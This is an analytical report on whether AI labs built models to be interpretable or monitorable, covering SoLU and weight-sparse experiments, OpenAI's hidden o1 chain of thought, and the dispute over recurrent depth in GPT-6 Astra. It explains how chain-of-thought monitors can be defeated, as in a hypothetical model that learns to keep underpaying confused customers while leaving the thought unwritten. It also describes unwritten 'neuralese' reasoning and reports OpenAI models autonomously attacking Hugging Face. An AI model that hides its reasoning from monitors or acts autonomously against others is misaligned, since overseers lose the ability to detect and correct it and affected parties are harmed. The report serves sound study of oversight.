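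Some of the researchers looked at text passages that strongly activated a neuron and spent a minute or two deciding whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They did not know which model each neuron came from. In models with one to 40 layers, the share of neurons that seemed interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers examined 60 neurons in each version of each model, so the gain in the largest one is about five neurons and could easily be chance. The lack of a clear gain at that size is a serious weakness in a method intended for large models.

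The drawback of the extra LayerNorm is that it enlarges small values again, so concepts spread across many neurons can survive in weak activations that are easy to overlook. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this and warned that someone who studied only the clear neurons might wrongly believe they understood everything. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can stand for one concept when strongly active and several when it is not. Anthropic's interpretability researchers later found counterexamples that convinced them that encouraging sparse activations was not enough to prevent neurons from standing for several concepts.

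The paper is still strong evidence of why and when Anthropic considered designing models to be easier to understand. Its introduction presents interpretability as a possible route to safer models, and the researchers propose choosing architectures partly for how easy they are to reverse-engineer. Amodei, who was running Anthropic by then, drafted the paper with Chris Olah, so the head of the company was considering architecture as a safety question by mid-2022. Training a 50-billion-parameter model for the experiment was also expensive, which suggests that Anthropic took the question seriously.

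But the paper reports experiments, not a decision about a product. Elhage and colleagues wrote that if an interpretable design performed worse, a company would have to spend millions of dollars more to get an equally good model, and they called this "a tough sell" even for dramatic gains in interpretability. Anthropic does not disclose the architecture of its current Claude models, so readers cannot tell from the system cards whether it ever accepted such a cost.

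### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI tried a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), training small models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Weights determine how strongly a model's neurons affect one another, and in an ordinary, or dense, model nearly all of them are nonzero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

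Mixture-of-experts models such as Gemini 2.5 are sparse in a different sense, since each of their specialised parts uses nearly all of its weights. The word "sparse" in a technical report therefore does not show that a lab built the model to be understood.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text in a program with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (set of connected parts) that could do it reasonably well. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models of similar overall ability. The circuit for the quotation-mark task had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detected that a quotation had opened, another recorded which mark opened it, and a later layer copied that information to the end of the text.

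The researchers also used their understanding to predict mistakes. In another task, the model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the text it had read. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and cause an error, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction is better evidence than a plausible story about a neuron, because the explanation could have failed the test. However, a small circuit isn't always easy to understand, and the researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

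The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on suitable blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think better engineering could make sparse models more efficient, but not as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that training interpretable frontier models from scratch this way is infeasible.

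They instead suggest more limited uses, such as studying sparse models as capable as GPT-3 for patterns that might also occur in larger models, or training a sparse model to mirror a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), also mentions the possibility of finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability that "might be easier to put in production", which is a hope for a later technique, not a description of an existing product. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), other researchers studied the sparse models and found that they could explain many of the remaining weights individually, far more than in a dense model.

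OpenAI justifies the design by saying that interpretability could improve oversight and give early warning of unsafe or misaligned behaviour, and that relying entirely on written reasoning is a brittle strategy. It published these reasons together with the amount of compute the method needs, and it released the models so that outsiders could check the results. But this was an experiment, and OpenAI did not give up any performance in a product. It found that the design needed too much compute for its largest models.

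### From a paper to a product

A paper can establish that its authors had a safety reason for a method by a certain date, and that the method had a measured effect on the models they tested. It cannot show whether the company later used the method in a product, or why. If outsiders learned that a product used one of these methods, what they could infer about the lab's motive would depend on what the lab gave up to use it.

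| Method | Main cost to the lab | What use in a product would suggest about motive |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Paying people to compare outputs | Very little, since it also makes a better product |
| SoLU with the extra LayerNorm | Almost none | Interpretability may have broken a tie, but the lab gave up little |
| SoLU alone | A model about 1.4 to 2 times as large for the same performance | Strong evidence of a safety motive, if the lab knew the cost beforehand |
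| Weight-sparse training | 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power | Very strong evidence, but the cost makes it impractical for a frontier model |

Using the cheapest version of SoLU is, in one respect, better evidence of a design choice for alignability than using RLHF. This version offers no clear gain in performance, so a lab has few commercial reasons to choose it, and interpretability would be a better explanation. However, Anthropic's later doubts about the approach also weakened the interpretability reason for choosing it.

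The computing power a method requires also affects whether outsiders could detect a lab's use of it. If a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the zeros and find the activation function in the code needed to run the model. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs such as price and speed. A model that needed 100 times as much computing power as its rivals would be very hard to sell at a similar price, so outsiders can be fairly confident that the leading chatbots are not weight-sparse in OpenAI's sense. They could not rule out SoLU this way, because a slowdown of less than 1% in training would not be visible in the product.

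## OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The model wrote out a chain of thought before it answered, but users never saw the original text, and ChatGPT showed them a model-written summary instead. Developers who used o1-preview in their own software paid for the hidden tokens as if they were part of the answer, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). OpenAI suggested budgeting for about 25,000 of these tokens on prompts that suited the model.

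Hiding the reasoning from users was a product decision, but it bears on alignability because OpenAI linked it to its decision to leave the chain of thought alone during training so that the company could monitor it. Unlike the experiments with SoLU and sparse weights, the decision to hide the reasoning shaped a product OpenAI sold, and the company gave a safety reason for it on the day of release.

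### The accounts from 2024 and 2026

OpenAI explained the decision in two paragraphs of its launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mostly in terms of monitoring. If the hidden reasoning is faithful and legible, OpenAI wrote, it lets the company "read the mind" of the model, and the company might one day check it for signs that the model is manipulating a user. OpenAI said this works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so it could not train the reasoning to comply with company policies or to please users. It also did not want users to see an "unaligned" chain of thought.

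OpenAI then said it had weighed several factors, "including user experience, competitive advantage, and the option" of monitoring the reasoning. It did not rank them, and the word "including" means there may have been others. Monitoring comes last in the list, as an option for later, although OpenAI spends far more of the explanation on it than on competition.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was much more definite in the essay *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026. He wrote that the company had hidden o1-preview's reasoning "to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term". Supervision here means grading the reasoning itself during training. In a footnote, he called preventing distillation (training one model on another's output) a secondary reason. He wrote that monitorability had "explicitly been the bigger priority for us throughout development".

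Pachocki had already discussed the decision in April 2026 on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to the edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that monitoring was the primary motivation "for me" and that he hadn't wanted to consider releasing the model any other way. He recalled some internal discussion and said he had not initially thought about distillation, but he considered it a valid concern that had "definitely been a big factor as well".

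### How showing the reasoning could change it

In the interview, Pachocki also connected hiding the chain of thought to monitoring it. He said that a lab that routinely shows users the chain of thought will eventually have to train it, for the same reasons that it trains everything else it ships to be helpful and harmless.

Suppose a shop's customer service model writes in its reasoning that a customer seems confused and would probably accept a smaller refund than the shop owes. The customer posts a screenshot, and the lab responds by penalising sentences like that one in training. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer looking for confused customers to underpay, or by continuing to do so without writing it down. A grader that sees only the reasoning rewards both equally. If the model learns to leave the thought unwritten, the reasoning looks better, but customers are still underpaid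 and a monitor reading the reasoning no longer sees the warning sign.

A lab therefore can't expect to publish its models' reasoning, leave it untrained, and always find it fit to show. OpenAI chose to hide o1's reasoning, while DeepSeek shows R1's in full. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. This is a mild case of readers' preferences shaping a chain of thought, although DeepSeek may have wanted readable text whether or not it planned to make it public.

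Hiding the chain of thought removes only one source of pressure to train on it. A lab can still train on hidden reasoning, for instance because its own staff dislike what they read. Pachocki also acknowledges that the boundary between reasoning and other output has blurred since o1-preview. Newer models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions.

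The arrangement also makes the model harder for everyone outside OpenAI to oversee, because customers can't check the chain of thought for manipulation and have to trust that OpenAI is looking. Willison objected on launch day that hiding how the model evaluated a complex prompt was a big step backwards for developers, who depend on transparency. In the interview, Pachocki called the summaries "a bit of a stopgap" and said the longer-term solution was for models to talk to users while they work. A lab could train those messages to be polite and useful while leaving the private reasoning alone.

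### Distillation as a rival motive

In distillation, a developer collects one model's output and trains another model to produce similar text, usually by supervised fine-tuning, as Interconnects' *RL backlog* explains. If a rival can collect only final answers, its model has to learn how to reach them without examples of the reasoning. A full chain of thought also contains the intermediate steps, abandoned attempts and corrections, so it is much more useful for training.

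OpenAI had good reason to think those steps were valuable. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview from October 2024, Lightman said he had waited a long time to see a language model notice that it was stuck, step back and try another approach. He became much more confident in the project when a model built during o1's development began to do this and beat the team's earlier systems at math. Anyone who could download large numbers of o1's chains of thought could have trained a model on examples of this behaviour without repeating the years of research.

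Willison took "competitive advantage" in the announcement to mean preventing rivals from training models on o1's reasoning. The phrase could also cover secrecy, since a rival might learn something about OpenAI's method just from reading a few chains of thought. But OpenAI printed o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems in the announcement itself. These examples show competitors what the reasoning looks like but are far too few to train a model on, so OpenAI seems to have worried more about bulk copying. The examples also fit the monitoring motive, because OpenAI chose them and could leave out anything embarrassing.

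A Sequoia investor praised OpenAI for admitting that its decision to hide o1's reasoning was partly competitive, and asked the o1 team whether the decision had been contentious. Noam Brown didn't think it had been. He compared it to the decision not to share a frontier model's weights and said there were "a lot of risks" in sharing the thinking process. Labs withhold weights to stop both rivals from copying a model and criminals from misusing it, so it's unclear from the comparison which risks he meant. He did not mention monitoring, but this was a short spoken answer to a question about competition.

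### Why hiding the text fits both motives

A lab would hide the raw reasoning whether it wanted to protect monitoring or stop distillation, so OpenAI's decision to hide it doesn't help an outsider tell which was its main reason. The table applies the odds formula for prior reasons to this case. It assumes the outsider starts out thinking the two reasons are equally likely to be the main one, and it treats each piece of evidence separately. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

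| Evidence | Chance if monitoring was the main reason | Chance if distillation was the main reason | Confidence in monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab hides the raw text | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| The launch announcement mentions monitoring | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A memo from before launch gives monitoring as the main reason | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| A memo from before launch discusses only rivals | 3% | 30% | 9% |

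In the top row the two chances are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, whatever the outsider's starting odds. Someone who was 20% confident in the monitoring account would still be 20% confident after learning that the text was hidden, but would be about 71% confident after reading a memo that gave monitoring as the main reason.

OpenAI's mention of monitoring at o1's launch is weak evidence that monitoring was its main reason for hiding the chain of thought. A lab worried mainly about rivals would also have wanted to give a more flattering reason, though it might not have thought of monitoring. The memos are much stronger evidence because such a lab would seldom have written them.

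An outsider also shouldn't count the same testimony twice. Pachocki said in the April 2026 interview that monitoring was his main reason, and he was very likely to say so again in the September essay, so the essay adds little evidence on that point.

### The case for OpenAI's account and the case against it

The launch announcement is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. It contains the monitoring argument and the condition the argument depends on, that OpenAI must not train the reasoning to look good. OpenAI published this two years before Pachocki's essay, so he did not invent the safety reason to answer later criticism. OpenAI also volunteered a commercial reason, and Pachocki mentioned distillation in both of his accounts, which people inventing a safety motive would not usually do.

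Pachocki was also in a position to know OpenAI's reasons. He writes that OpenAI saw its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023 and understood the potential of monitoring as it developed them. That would have left about a year before o1's launch to consider whether to hide the chain of thought. He gave his April interview months before GPT-6 Astra was released and criticized for its monitorability, so that criticism can't explain why he put monitoring first.

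OpenAI's later research also fits the monitoring explanation. In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of evaluations for monitorability and studied how monitorability changes with pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses when answering. A company that cared only about keeping its models' reasoning from competitors would have had little need for this work. But the work came more than a year after o1's launch, and OpenAI could have come to value monitoring in the meantime.

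However, the order and weight of the reasons changed. In 2024 monitoring was an option OpenAI had weighed along with user experience and competition. By 2026 it was the purpose of the design. Pachocki's own descriptions also differ slightly. He called distillation "a big factor" in April and "a secondary reason" in September, and the motive he had described as his own became a priority "for us". Both descriptions can be true, because a big factor can still come second, but the later wording is more favourable to OpenAI. It also appeared when the company had more to gain from a good record on monitoring, in an essay that concedes OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

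The difference between "me" and "us" also matters because OpenAI listed competitive advantage as a reason at launch. Although Pachocki says distillation did not occur to him at first, somebody at the company probably raised it before the decision was final. If so, both reasons preceded the decision, though different people may have held them. Pachocki can speak with some authority about his own motives, but his word is weaker evidence of how the company as a whole ranked the two reasons. He calls the priority explicit in the footnote, which suggests that somebody wrote it down or at least said it in a meeting, but he does not cite a document.

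Monitoring was very likely one of OpenAI's reasons in 2024, but it is much less certain that it was the main one. It is harder still to tell whether it was decisive. Pachocki's refusal to consider another kind of release suggests that he would have hidden the text even if no rival could have copied it. Brown's comparison with model weights suggests that some of his colleagues might have hidden it even if monitoring had not been a reason, in which case neither monitoring nor the risk of copying was decisive.

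Hiding o1's chain of thought annoyed developers who wanted to see what they were paying for, but it also protected OpenAI from rivals, so outsiders can't tell whether the company made a net sacrifice.

### Observations that would separate the motives

Internal records from before September 2024 would be the most useful evidence. A memo proposing to hide the reasoning so that nobody would be tempted to train it would support Pachocki's account, especially if it included a discussion of what OpenAI should do if distillation were not a problem. Minutes in which executives discussed only competitors would count heavily against his account. Records of rejected options would also help. For example, if staff proposed showing the raw reasoning to large business customers under contracts that banned training on it, a lab worried mainly about rivals could have agreed, but one worried about pressure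 to supervise the reasoning should have refused, because those customers would still complain about what they read.

Whether OpenAI refrained from supervising the reasoning is also a good test of its motive. A lab that hides the reasoning to keep it monitorable has to leave it ungraded in training, while a lab that hides it only to keep it from rivals can grade it freely. Pachocki says OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule", which allows for lapses, and accidental lapses reveal little about why a lab adopted the rule. Even perfect compliance would not settle the question, because leaving the reasoning ungraded may just be the easiest way to train a capable model.

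The announcement does not make entirely clear what the rule covered in 2024. OpenAI wrote that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, but the safety section reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". OpenAI had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI then graded only the model's answers, but they conflict if it also rewarded reasoning that sounded compliant. Records of what the graders could see during training would resolve this.

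The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was something like a natural experiment, because competitors could now read a strong model's full reasoning for free and users began to expect it. When a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would ever release its models' reasoning tokens, chief executive Sam Altman promised a "much more helpful and detailed version" and referred to R1, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History" Regarding Open Source*. By February 12, OpenAI's o3-mini was showing a more detailed account of its reasoning. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described this as a response to DeepSeek and attributed the earlier secrecy to fear of rivals.

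A more detailed version of the chain of thought gives competitors more to train on, so OpenAI gave up some protection against distillation when a rival made openness attractive. More than a year later, Pachocki was still defending the decision to keep the raw text private, which the monitoring argument requires. This favours OpenAI's account only slightly, because the raw text would have been more useful to rivals than any edited version, and a lab worried about distillation could have settled on the same compromise.

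Other labs now accept the argument for keeping reasoning private, at least through their industry body. In its brief of January 27, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, declined to recommend that developers publish their models' internal chains of thought. It wanted developers to be able to prioritize faithful reasoning without outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" it for the public. Pachocki describes the same mechanism. But the Forum's members also have an interest in keeping their models' reasoning from one another, so it would probably have declined anyway. The brief appeared 16 months after o1-preview, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI was thinking in 2024.

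The Forum's objection applies only to public disclosure. An independent researcher who reads raw reasoning in confidence creates little pressure to clean it up, and can report whether the lab seems to have trained it to be presentable. Such access also carries little risk of distillation, so either kind of lab could allow it, but a lab that values monitoring has more reason to want it. Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research spends much of his time reading unfiltered reasoning from frontier labs' models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, and OpenAI has let the evaluation group METR read raw text. An agreement from 2024 to share o1-preview's raw reasoning with such groups would be better evidence of OpenAI's original motive than access it granted later, when monitoring had become a public part of its safety work.

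## OpenAI's statement that it limited recurrence in Astra

In September 2026, a dispute about GPT-6 Astra raised the question of how much of its reasoning a model needs to write down, whereas the argument over o1 had been about who could read the model's chain of thought. According to press reports, OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra but limited it to keep the model's reasoning readable. Unlike the decision about o1, this one concerned the model's architecture.

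### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer runs its layers once for each token it writes. A model with recurrent depth, also called looping, runs some or all of its layers several times before writing each token, using the same weights on every pass. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its full stack of 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers' worth of computation. The second pass nearly doubles the computation per token but doesn't increase the memory the model takes up.

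Looping therefore requires more computation per token, which seems to contradict the usual explanation of why a lab would want it. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) reports that studies have found looped models matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Such savings would need another source. A looped model may perform as well as a larger one that needs more memory and chips. It may also loop selectively, as in a design Raschka describes, where a learned router gives easy tokens one pass and harder tokens two or more. A model that does more work per token may also need to write fewer reasoning tokens.

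The last of these savings worries people who monitor models. In a hypothetical example, a 60-layer model solves a problem by writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes 60,000 layer-steps. A looped version runs 20 of its layers three times, so each token takes 100 layer-steps, but it needs only 400 tokens, or 40,000 layer-steps in total. The lab uses a third less computation, and a monitor has 600 fewer tokens to read. The model now does the unwritten steps in lists of numbers that people can't read, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese".

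Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation steps that a model can perform without passing through readable text. Looping and adding ordinary layers both increase it. Whether looping harms oversight therefore depends mostly on how many loops the model runs.

### The leak and OpenAI's replies

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, and it discussed the story the next day in a podcast episode, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article's source, an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, said the technique had improved the model's performance but would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. The reporters added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but people inside and outside OpenAI were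 worried about what would happen if developers took the technique much further.

The LessWrong forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that, according to the article, OpenAI's approach resembled a design that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, and that the company was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

Pachocki replied on X a few hours later. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model has to perform one after another. He conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons were "not contingent on architecture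 changes".

Many readers took more from the post than Pachocki wrote. He does not mention looping or say that OpenAI limited anything, let alone why. Astra's depth could be modest because OpenAI capped the loops for safety, because extra loops stopped improving the model, or because Astra does not loop at all, contrary to the report. Pachocki also does not explain how he counted depth, and he compares Astra with GPT-4, whose depth is not publicly known because OpenAI has never published its architecture.

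The fuller claim comes from Kahn, who writes that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. Kahn paraphrases them, so it is unclear which of them gave this reason or exactly what they said.

Other OpenAI employees were reassuring but not much more specific. Tomek Korbak, by then a researcher at the company, wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a frontier-scale model that was recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable would be among the darkest of the current AI era, and that this day had not come. Read literally, his statement implies that Astra is not recurrent, but he probably meant models that do most of their reasoning outside text. His colleague Micah Carroll said it was false that OpenAI was using neuralese models. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, would neither confirm nor deny the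 report, and argued that publishing technical methods speeds up their spread to other developers. This is a real safety reason to say little about an architecture, but a company could equally use it to protect a commercial secret.

### The system card and the missing details

OpenAI released Astra and its system card on September 3. In the card's only remark about architecture, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not differentially responsible for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. OpenAI separately reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The card contains no similar assurance about this second ability, which is the one that looping would be expected to increase most directly.

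OpenAI found that the increase in control was correlated with the increase in what its models can do without written reasoning. If looping contributed to what the models can do without written reasoning, it could also have indirectly increased their control. OpenAI may have ruled this out by comparing versions of the model with and without the architectural change, but it published no such comparison. It also does not explain the word "differentially", which could mean that the architecture had no effect, or that it had no more effect than an ordinary increase in model size.

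In earlier work, OpenAI had found that models' control over their chain of thought decreased quickly with more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In Astra, by contrast, control increased during reinforcement learning. This gives OpenAI some reason to suspect that training, not architecture, caused the fall in monitorability, but it doesn't rule out architecture, since the same training could have a different effect on a different design. On X, Korbak went further than the card and said OpenAI believed that the whole fall came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning.

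Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture. In the post that Kahn quotes, Pachocki promises only to explain why monitorability is falling, which he did on September 6 in the essay *An Alien Mind*. He attributes the fall to the blurred boundary between reasoning and other output, models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning, and better pretraining, which has made models much smarter even when they write nothing down. He does not describe Astra's architecture. The system card's changelog, which runs to September 29, lists new appendices on two smaller models and on OpenAI's personal agents, but nothing about architecture. Raschka was still writing of "architecture rumors" in a long article on looped transformers after the release.

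The table below separates what OpenAI put on the record from what others reported or inferred.

| Statement | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information, from an unnamed person | Reported, and implied by Kahn's paraphrase of OpenAI staff |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, on X | On the record, with no figure for either model |
| OpenAI limited looping to keep reasoning legible | The Information, and Kahn paraphrasing OpenAI researchers | Reported, and absent from Pachocki's post |
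| Architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning | OpenAI, in the system card | On the record, without supporting data |
| Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, in its safety overview | On the record, with test results in the system card |
| Astra runs three or four loops | The LessWrong post | A guess based on Pachocki's reply |

### The July 2025 paper as a standard

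Many critics judged OpenAI by *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the joint paper of July 2025. Its roughly 40 authors include Pachocki and three of the people who criticised OpenAI in September 2026: Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Korbak was one of its two lead authors, before he joined OpenAI. The two sides therefore started from much the same view of why readable reasoning matters.

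Korbak and colleagues list new architectures among the developments that could make reasoning unreadable. They warn that models that can reason at length in their internal numbers might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They cite the same work by Geiping and colleagues that The Information later linked to Astra. They also ask researchers to study whether hybrid designs could keep models partly monitorable, which is roughly what OpenAI seems to claim Astra's design does.

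The paper asks fairly modest things of developers: to build good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards along with the methods and limitations, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. It suggests documenting a decision to use an unmonitorable architecture only as an example of the last request. It sets no maximum depth and does not rule out looping, and it accepts that a developer might give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. The authors signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit OpenAI to anything.

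OpenAI met most of these requests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), including Pachocki, released most of the datasets from the company's monitorability tests. The Astra card has a long section of results, many unflattering. OpenAI also writes there that it released the model despite the decline because Astra is more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions. The paper allows for this kind of trade.

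OpenAI did not publish an account of its architecture decision. It could reply that the paper's example covers only designs without a monitorable chain of thought, and that Astra still has one. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it allows a lab to move towards opaque reasoning in small steps without ever having to explain itself.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the standards group Guidelight AI Standards, used a stricter test. Before Pachocki replied, Adler wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Many safety researchers did think labs should not use opaque recurrence, but the joint paper doesn't prohibit it, and nobody had agreed on how much recurrence would be too much.

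### How easily OpenAI could add loops

Pachocki's figure reassured some of the first critics, but their main worry remained. Several experts told Kahn that they were concerned less about Astra's own reasoning than about OpenAI normalizing the technique. Kokotajlo wrote to Pachocki that even if OpenAI stopped here, others might not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Shlegeris said he did not know whether Astra would be much harder to monitor than earlier models, according to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. He was concerned that OpenAI would be able to increase the recurrence massively.

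Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said labs stood to lose a way to investigate incidents. After several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators worked out what happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought.

Tech Brew reported that Greenblatt at first said Astra's reported design could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Pachocki replied, Greenblatt welcomed the information about depth but pointed out that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. To make an ordinary transformer deeper, a lab has to add layers and train them, but with a looped model it might only have to run the existing layers more times, perhaps after a little extra training. Greenblatt wanted to know whether OpenAI could do this with Astra, whether Astra's ability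 to reason without text was above the existing trend, and whether the design made it natural to add far more loops in the next model. He said he would be much less concerned if the model used only a few loops and more would not help much.

Published models give some support to each side. Geiping and colleagues trained their model, Huginn, with an average of 32 loops and found that it could make use of 64. However, Huginn has only 3.5 billion parameters, and larger looped models have used fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* mentions Ouro, with four loops, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, with two. In one series of small models, performance became unpredictable when researchers ran more loops than they had used in training. The writer had asked an AI model to compile this survey and had not read most of the papers, so the details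 need checking, but Raschka's account of Nanbeige also suggests that extra loops can be of little use. Nanbeige's developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, and that further passes brought barely any gains while making training much slower. All of these models are much smaller than Astra, and OpenAI may have found a way around their limits.

Raschka thought the alarm was mostly misplaced because reusing layers does not by itself suppress any text, although some press coverage had suggested that the technique hides a model's chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. A looped model might write less because it can do more per token, but a lab would get the same effect by building a larger model, which OpenAI had done many times without anyone calling it neuralese. The LessWrong post similarly compares a 32-layer model that runs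 twice with a 64-layer model that runs once, and finds no reason why the first should be harder to monitor.

This is a good answer to the claim that Astra's reasoning is hidden, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's concern about how easily the depth could change later. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also co-wrote the joint paper, accepted both points. He was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but thought the risk of gradually moving to a very large number of loops was serious.

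Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubted that a limit on depth would help much unless it was very low. He had asked specialists in circuit complexity, the study of what computations of limited depth can do, and reported that they considered a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". If he is right, a model with "limited" recurrence could still do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. But the same objection would apply to large models that do not loop.

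### The five parts of the claim

The description is *asserted only*. Pachocki has publicly given a rough figure for depth, and if it were false, he would risk his reputation with colleagues who know the real figure. But OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the loops, their number or the cap it set on them. Outsiders also can't inspect the weights, which they could do with Nanbeige.

The general principle that limiting depth helps oversight is *supported*. A model that can do less between tokens has to write down more of any long calculation, and in OpenAI's tests Astra could not hide its reasoning on tasks that required it to write. The size of the benefit in Astra is unknown because nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with a version that has more loops. Astra is also less monitorable than its predecessor, despite the limit.

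What OpenAI gave up by limiting recurrence is unknown. If more loops would have made Astra better or cheaper, the company made a real sacrifice. It may also have made Astra easier for rivals to distil, since Kahn notes that obscuring part of a model's reasoning makes distillation harder. But if Astra resembles Nanbeige, and extra loops slow down training for little gain, OpenAI would have used a small number anyway and gave up nothing by setting the limit.

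The timing is also *asserted only*, although the circumstantial evidence is better here. Pachocki had signed a paper naming this kind of architecture as a threat more than a year before Astra's release. In a talk published in November 2025, Korbak, who already worked at OpenAI, called a move to architectures that reason outside text "probably most worrying". The legibility reason also appears in The Information's original article, so OpenAI did not invent it in response to the public criticism that followed, though it may have known that the article was coming. This makes it likely that somebody at OpenAI raised the concern during Astra's development, but no public document shows that this happened before OpenAI settled the number of loops.

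It is unknown whether legibility was decisive. Using few loops also makes training more stable and reduces the compute and time needed to produce each token, and any of these advantages might have been enough to justify the limit. The most helpful evidence would be an internal experiment comparing Astra's performance at different numbers of loops. If performance was still improving at the number OpenAI chose, the engineering reasons would explain much less of the decision.

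## Testing the Astra statement from outside

Outsiders cannot inspect Astra to see whether it loops, or how many times. OpenAI has published only one figure, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but outsiders can work out what that would rule out if it is true. They can also give Astra problems to solve without written reasoning and see which ones it can solve.

### Counting the steps between written tokens

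The number of layers is only a rough guide to how much a model can work out before it writes the next token, because engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers involve more steps than others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a stricter count. They break a model down into simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers and produces one. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so only those that have to wait for one another add to the depth.

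They then mark every point where the computation passes through something a person can read, such as a token in the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two of these points. There are usually many ways to compute the same result, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that one is generally impractical, but any way that works gives an upper limit, so published figures are upper limits.

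If additions done at the same time count as one step, a computer can add eight numbers in three steps. It adds four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding *n* numbers this way takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. Most of a transformer's computation consists of long sums like this.

Redwood Research published its own version of the measure on September 10, 2026, a week after Astra's release, and expanded it in November into a paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). The main addition is a rule for which tokens count as readable. A token qualifies if the model first learned to use it by imitating text or other material that people understand, and developers have not since rebuilt the model to treat tokens as a code for something else. It still qualifies if later training has garbled the reasoning.

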